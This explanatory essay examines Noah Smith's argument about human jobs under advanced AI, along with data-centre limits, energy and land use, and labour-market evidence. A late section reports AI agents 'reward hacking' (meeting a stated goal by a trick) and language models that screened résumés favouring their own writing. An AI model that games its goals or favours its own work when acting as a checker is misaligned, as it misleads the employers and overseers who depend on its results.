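Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) three days before the repost. The bill would stop all building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, counter job losses from AI, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. After that, new data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, and affected communities could reject them. Existing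 centres could keep running, so the bill would freeze their number and size until those laws passed, though it sets no numerical cap. Portuondo and Davidson (2026), in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill*, judged it unlikely to advance in that Congress.

Any national limit might push data centres abroad. The Senate bill would ban exports of AI chips to data centres in countries without comparable laws. Smith does not explain in his preface how a milder limit would deal with such moves.

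In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (Noahpinion, August 2026), Smith called the competition for natural resources "the real point of my post". He still favoured limits in the long run, but warned that banning data centers now would cut off the main source of American growth. New York had imposed a moratorium in July, and in September Rick Newman counted at least 16 states considering a ban or a pause (*Vilifying Data Centers is Silly*, 2026). Waiting makes sense if AI is not yet taking energy that people need, but by the time it does, its owners may be richer and harder to legislate against.

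### Electricity and land so far

American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. That is about as much as Malaysia used, and a little over 4% of the American total. In August 2026, Smith put the share at more than 7% and said it appeared to be growing exponentially. The two figures may not count the same things, so comparing them gives a rough idea of growth at best, and both include computing unrelated to AI. If data centres started at 7% of the total and their electricity use doubled four times while all other use stayed the same, they would use more than half of the total.

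In a Pew survey that Smith cites, 38% of Americans said that data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs. The survey measures opinion, and bills change for many reasons. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) names the war between the United States and Iran as the most visible influence on energy rates. Data centres can raise bills by competing for existing power, or lower them by sharing the cost of power lines that households would otherwise pay for alone. Separating these effects would require comparing similar places with and without new data centres. Even a steep rise in bills would be much less severe than Smith's scenario, in which people cannot buy food.

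The grid is struggling to keep up with demand from data centres, as Knowledge Problem describes, but long waits for a connection don't show that energy has replaced chips as the scarce input. The share of data centres' revenue that goes to electricity is a better sign. In the example of the $2 chip, electricity at household prices costs 17 cents an hour, so nearly all the value goes to the chip and whatever else is needed to run it. If electricity began to take most of the revenue, Smith's scenario would be much closer.

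Data centres themselves take up little land. Andy Masley, whom Willison (2026) quotes, calculates that American farmers sold 77 times as much land between 2000 and 2024 as all data centres will occupy in 2028, and grew more food than ever on the rest. The land sold was about the size of Colorado, so the data centres would cover an area a little smaller than Rhode Island. But this counts only the data centres' own property, and Newman was worried about solar farms too. Solar panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity, while crops typically store 1% or less, so a landowner who cared only about energy would usually choose panels over crops.

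High energy prices would also encourage firms to build power plants, which would bring prices back down. An AI that is better than people at everything could build the plants. Energy could then stay cheap until land, minerals or sunlight ran short. The sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface carries several thousand times as much energy as people now use. But if energy use kept pace with an economy growing 20% a year, the faster of the two rates Smith imagines, it would grow 4,000-fold in about 45 years.

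## How the post was received and what Smith has said since

Smith recalled in 2026 that his essay had "ignited a firestorm of discussion and criticism". Substack, which hosts Noahpinion, does not show how many people read a post, so the essay's audience is hard to measure. The newsletter directory Sidestack lists more than 450,000 free and more than 10,000 paying subscribers for the blog, though it may have had fewer in March 2024.

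Kevin Drum called the essay a "clever counterargument" on Jabberwocking that month, but rejected it. Angry Bear's *Will AI take all the jobs?* (2024) set the two posts side by side and invited readers to discuss them. Newman first emailed Smith four days after the essay appeared. He apologised in case Smith felt "bombarded", since several mutual acquaintances had already mentioned Newman's thoughts on it. Readers later brought up the essay in the discussion under Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*.

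*Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?*, from the IC2 Institute, a research institute at the University of Texas, also cites Smith for the view that people "will not struggle to find work" even once AI dominates. Directly below that, it quotes Smith calling good jobs for most people "possible — perhaps even likely".

### The guarantee Smith did not give

Smith complained in 2026 that most people misread the post as saying humans will "definitely" have plentiful, high-paying jobs. He acknowledged that someone who read only the headline and introduction might get that impression.

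The headline encourages this reading more than Smith admits. "Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI" has no "could" in it, and the subtitle calls comparative advantage "incredibly powerful". Smith hedges in the introduction, but he leaves out the condition his argument depends on, that something limits AI without also limiting people. The heading "'Possible' doesn't mean 'guaranteed'" appears only after he has made the full hopeful case.

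In 2026, Smith's original page had a partial paywall. The free part ended just after the example of Marc and his secretary, before any mention of compute or energy. If the paywall was in the same place in 2024, many people read only the hopeful opening. Those who reached the end found an update in which Smith claimed that "no amount of physical abundance" would make comparative advantage irrelevant, which made the argument sound unconditional again.

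The misreading was easy to make, but it explains only part of the criticism. Drum and Newman disputed whether anything would keep compute scarce enough to protect people, and that objection applies to Smith's claim of "perhaps even likely" as much as to a guarantee. Clarification also failed to persuade some readers. In the comments under the repost on Noahpinion, one objected that AI had not yet created a single new job. Another replied that the objector had missed the point, because Smith's argument doesn't need new jobs. The first reader answered that they hadn't missed the point but didn't believe it.

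### Young workers in the payroll data

Smith's 2025 posts on employment were about the AI that companies were already using. In *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy* (20 July 2025), he wrote that AI had not yet had a detectable negative effect on the job market. He added that it might start "killing jobs en masse" someday soon, and wrote, "We don't know."

Part of the post discussed new graduates, whose advantage over non-graduates in finding work had narrowed. Several writers had blamed AI. In response, Smith cited Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab, a research centre, who pointed out that most of the change came before generative AI existed. The passage appears in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on the economics of AI*.

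*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provided stronger evidence of an effect on young workers the next month. It used monthly records of individual workers from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare employment by age and by occupations' exposure to AI. In the first version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers rose 6% to 9%. In the November version, with data through September, the relative decline for young workers in exposed occupations was 16%, after controlling for shocks to their employers. The effect was mainly on the number of jobs and much less on pay, and it occurred mostly in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting workers.

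Smith doubted the result in *AI and jobs, again* (Noahpinion, 30 August 2025). He couldn't see why AI would hurt only the young. A software company that needs fewer engineers might stop hiring 22-year-olds, but it would be unlikely to seek out 40-year-olds, yet employment of middle-aged workers in the same occupations had grown. Pay growth hadn't slowed either, though he would expect it to if demand for labour had dropped. Over any three years some group will do worse than the rest, and he suspected that researchers were picking out such groups and blaming AI.

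Smith then added an explanation by the economist Joshua Gans that would answer his main objection. Gans suggests that AI may substitute for formal education, which is most of what new graduates offer, while making experience more valuable. Smith's point about 40-year-olds is also weaker than it looks, because the number of employees in an age group can grow without any new hiring if existing staff stay longer or age into the group.

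The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* came out on 12 August 2026. According to Leng Mou (2026), in *Young People's Plight Is Not Just "Harder to Find Work"*, an article for the Chinese site Huxiu, the gap grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mainly because firms hired fewer young people. The 19% compares young workers in exposed occupations with less exposed workers of the same age, so it does not mean that a fifth of the exposed workers lost their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide displacement and do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates the spread of generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys.

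Researchers who use the government's household survey, the Current Population Survey, have found little evidence that AI is affecting jobs. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, tried five measures of exposure to AI. By Smith's account, three showed no detectable difference in unemployment between more and less exposed workers, and the other two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cautions that the survey's sample is much smaller than ADP's, which makes it hard to study narrow age groups.

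Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the same survey for June to August 2026 in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They chose those months because graduates' unemployment tends to be high in summer and because 2026 might be the first year in which AI use was wide enough to show an effect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who said they wanted a job but were left out of the official count made the rate nearly two points higher, but there was still no significant increase.

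These findings are compatible. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but the graduate is not unemployed.

### From good jobs to good lives

In 2026 the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin interviewed Smith on their podcast, Justified Posteriors. In the transcript, *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction* (2026), Fradkin suggests that Smith is optimistic about employment in the age of AI. Smith replies, "Oh, so employment, not necessarily," and adds that he is "pretty uncertain about that".

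Smith was optimistic about living standards. He said that as long as human society controls what AI produces, it will find ways to redistribute enough for everyone to live well. He was much less sure about what would happen if humans no longer owned AI. He was discussing AI far beyond today's, and his optimism no longer relied on jobs. His hopeful case had become a generous version of what his 2024 essay called the technologists' "final dystopia", a world where people survive only on welfare from AI's owners.

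He also told Benzell and Fradkin that economic growth was unlikely to exceed 20% in even one of the next 20 years, because of regulation, land use and the need to build physical things. That was the faster of the two growth rates in his essay.

Smith's April 2026 Noahpinion post *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* is mostly about the next few years, in which he expects companies to want generalists who can fill whatever gaps AI leaves. About the longer run, he wrote only that AI "may replace all human jobs (or maybe not)". In another post later that month, according to the summary in Personal Learnings, he imagined a future in which AI devalues human labour but redistribution succeeds. Society could then resemble a permanent "elite college", where people express themselves more through leisure and consumption than through careers.

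In *AI's big messaging pivot*, from 5 May, Smith set out an intuition that "a lot of people have" to explain why promises of new jobs do not reassure them about AI that can do everything. If AI becomes better than people at all tasks, he wrote, their only remaining value would come from comparative advantage, and that value "goes down and down" as data centres compete with them for land, food and energy. This is the statement most easily mistaken for a retraction, but in it Smith repeats the danger he had raised in 2024 without forecasting that it will come about.

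The post then discusses the argument that AI's defenders were converging on, that customers will always pay for a human touch. Smith was sceptical because he had seen people pay extra for a driverless taxi to avoid a human driver. A reader commenting on Noahpinion wished Smith would say whether he himself believed AI would make human labour more valuable.

### Keeping AI agents on track

Three weeks later, in *Your future job will be to keep AI on task* (2026), Smith described the work he expects people to do. He expects AI agents to take on longer and more complicated tasks with less supervision, which would give them more ways to drift from what people wanted, such as "reward hacking", or meeting the stated goal through a trick. A second AI can check the first, but it may have faults of its own. Smith cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which language models that screened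 résumés tended to prefer ones they had written themselves, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% across the major models. He concludes that a person will probably always have to do some of the checking. He compares the job to that of Bill Lumbergh, the plodding boss in the film *Office Space*, whose paperwork keeps cleverer engineers working for the company.

Smith returned to the idea on Labor Day, 7 September 2026, in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*. He argued that AI could replace human jobs wholesale only if it acted much more independently, and that this independence would make it less reliable from a human point of view. He therefore predicted that "humans will always have jobs keeping AI agents on track." Most of the post is about today's AI, but this prediction applies indefinitely.

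In the May post, Smith says that people will always have a "comparative advantage" at knowing what they want. He used the same term in his 2024 essay for a different argument, which supposed that AI was better at everything and that people still had work because compute was scarce. In the supervision argument, people have work because they do something better than AI, which is an absolute advantage. Smith had joked in the 2024 essay that technologists would see this kind of reasoning as a "pitiful coping mechanism".

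The two arguments also fail under different conditions. If compute were free and unlimited, scarcity would no longer protect jobs, but AI agents would still need supervisors. If AI could supervise AI perfectly, those supervisors would lose their jobs, but scarce compute could still leave other work for people. Personal Learnings conflates the two arguments by crediting "comparative advantage and opportunity cost" with preserving jobs that include keeping AI on task.

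Smith had allowed for the newer argument in his 2024 emails to Newman, and he has now proposed a skill that only people have. But this doesn't show that the jobs would be plentiful. If one supervisor could oversee agents doing the work of 100 people, employment would fall unless people wanted about 100 times as much of that work or other jobs appeared.

Knowing what you want is not in itself a job, either. A homeowner who tells a robot how to plant the garden isn't paid for it. The paid work is finding out what a customer or a company wants and making sure the AI delivers it. Smith thinks even a superintelligent AI would not do this well enough, because it would probably have goals of its own. That is a prediction about how well engineers will be able to control AI, and economics can't settle it.

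### What firms and workers report

Most of the Labor Day post is evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment. Smith notes that the employment rate for Americans of prime working age was close to its record high. He also cites a Census Bureau survey of companies that has included questions about AI since 2023. Most companies reported no change in total employment, and among the rest, more reported an increase than a decrease. Of the firms using AI, 44% said it supplemented or enhanced work an employee already did, 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a task no one had been doing. As Smith acknowledges, these figures count companies, not jobs. Cuts at one large employer could outweigh small increases at many others.

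Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), whom Smith also cites, found that companies tend to hire people when they adopt more AI, including for entry-level jobs. This is encouraging, but companies that are already growing may be more willing to adopt AI, and adopters may be taking business from rivals that then cut staff.

*Job Loss Fears in the First Years of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Hartley et al., 2026) compared workers' fears with what happened to them. By Smith's account, people in jobs more exposed to AI and people who used it for more of their working day were more afraid of being replaced. Yet the researchers found no correlation between exposure and actual job loss. Smith infers that people don't really know how they produce value at work. But the same pattern would appear if the workers who know AI best could foresee a change that hadn't happened yet.

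Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that chatbots had changed what workers in Denmark do without measurably changing their earnings or recorded hours. Their estimates, which Smith quotes in *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch.

None of this evidence tests the 2024 argument, because it all concerns AI that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The Economist, which Smith quotes in the Labor Day post, estimates that AI has created about a million American jobs, many of them in building data centres. Electricians get that work because AI cannot yet wire a building. The 2024 argument is about what happens once it can. A healthy labour market before then could be followed by the plentiful, high-paying jobs Smith predicts or by the collapse in wages that Korinek and Suh simulate. A further fall in young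 programmers' employment would not refute Smith either, since he never claimed that scarce compute would protect any particular occupation.

A real test of the argument would need companies that hire people for work AI does better, because the compute is worth more elsewhere. Smith points out that there are about as many translators as in 2022, although it seems obvious how AI could replace them. The price of compute can hardly explain this, since translating a page takes very little of it. More likely, clients still want things the software does not provide, such as someone to take responsibility for the wording of a contract.
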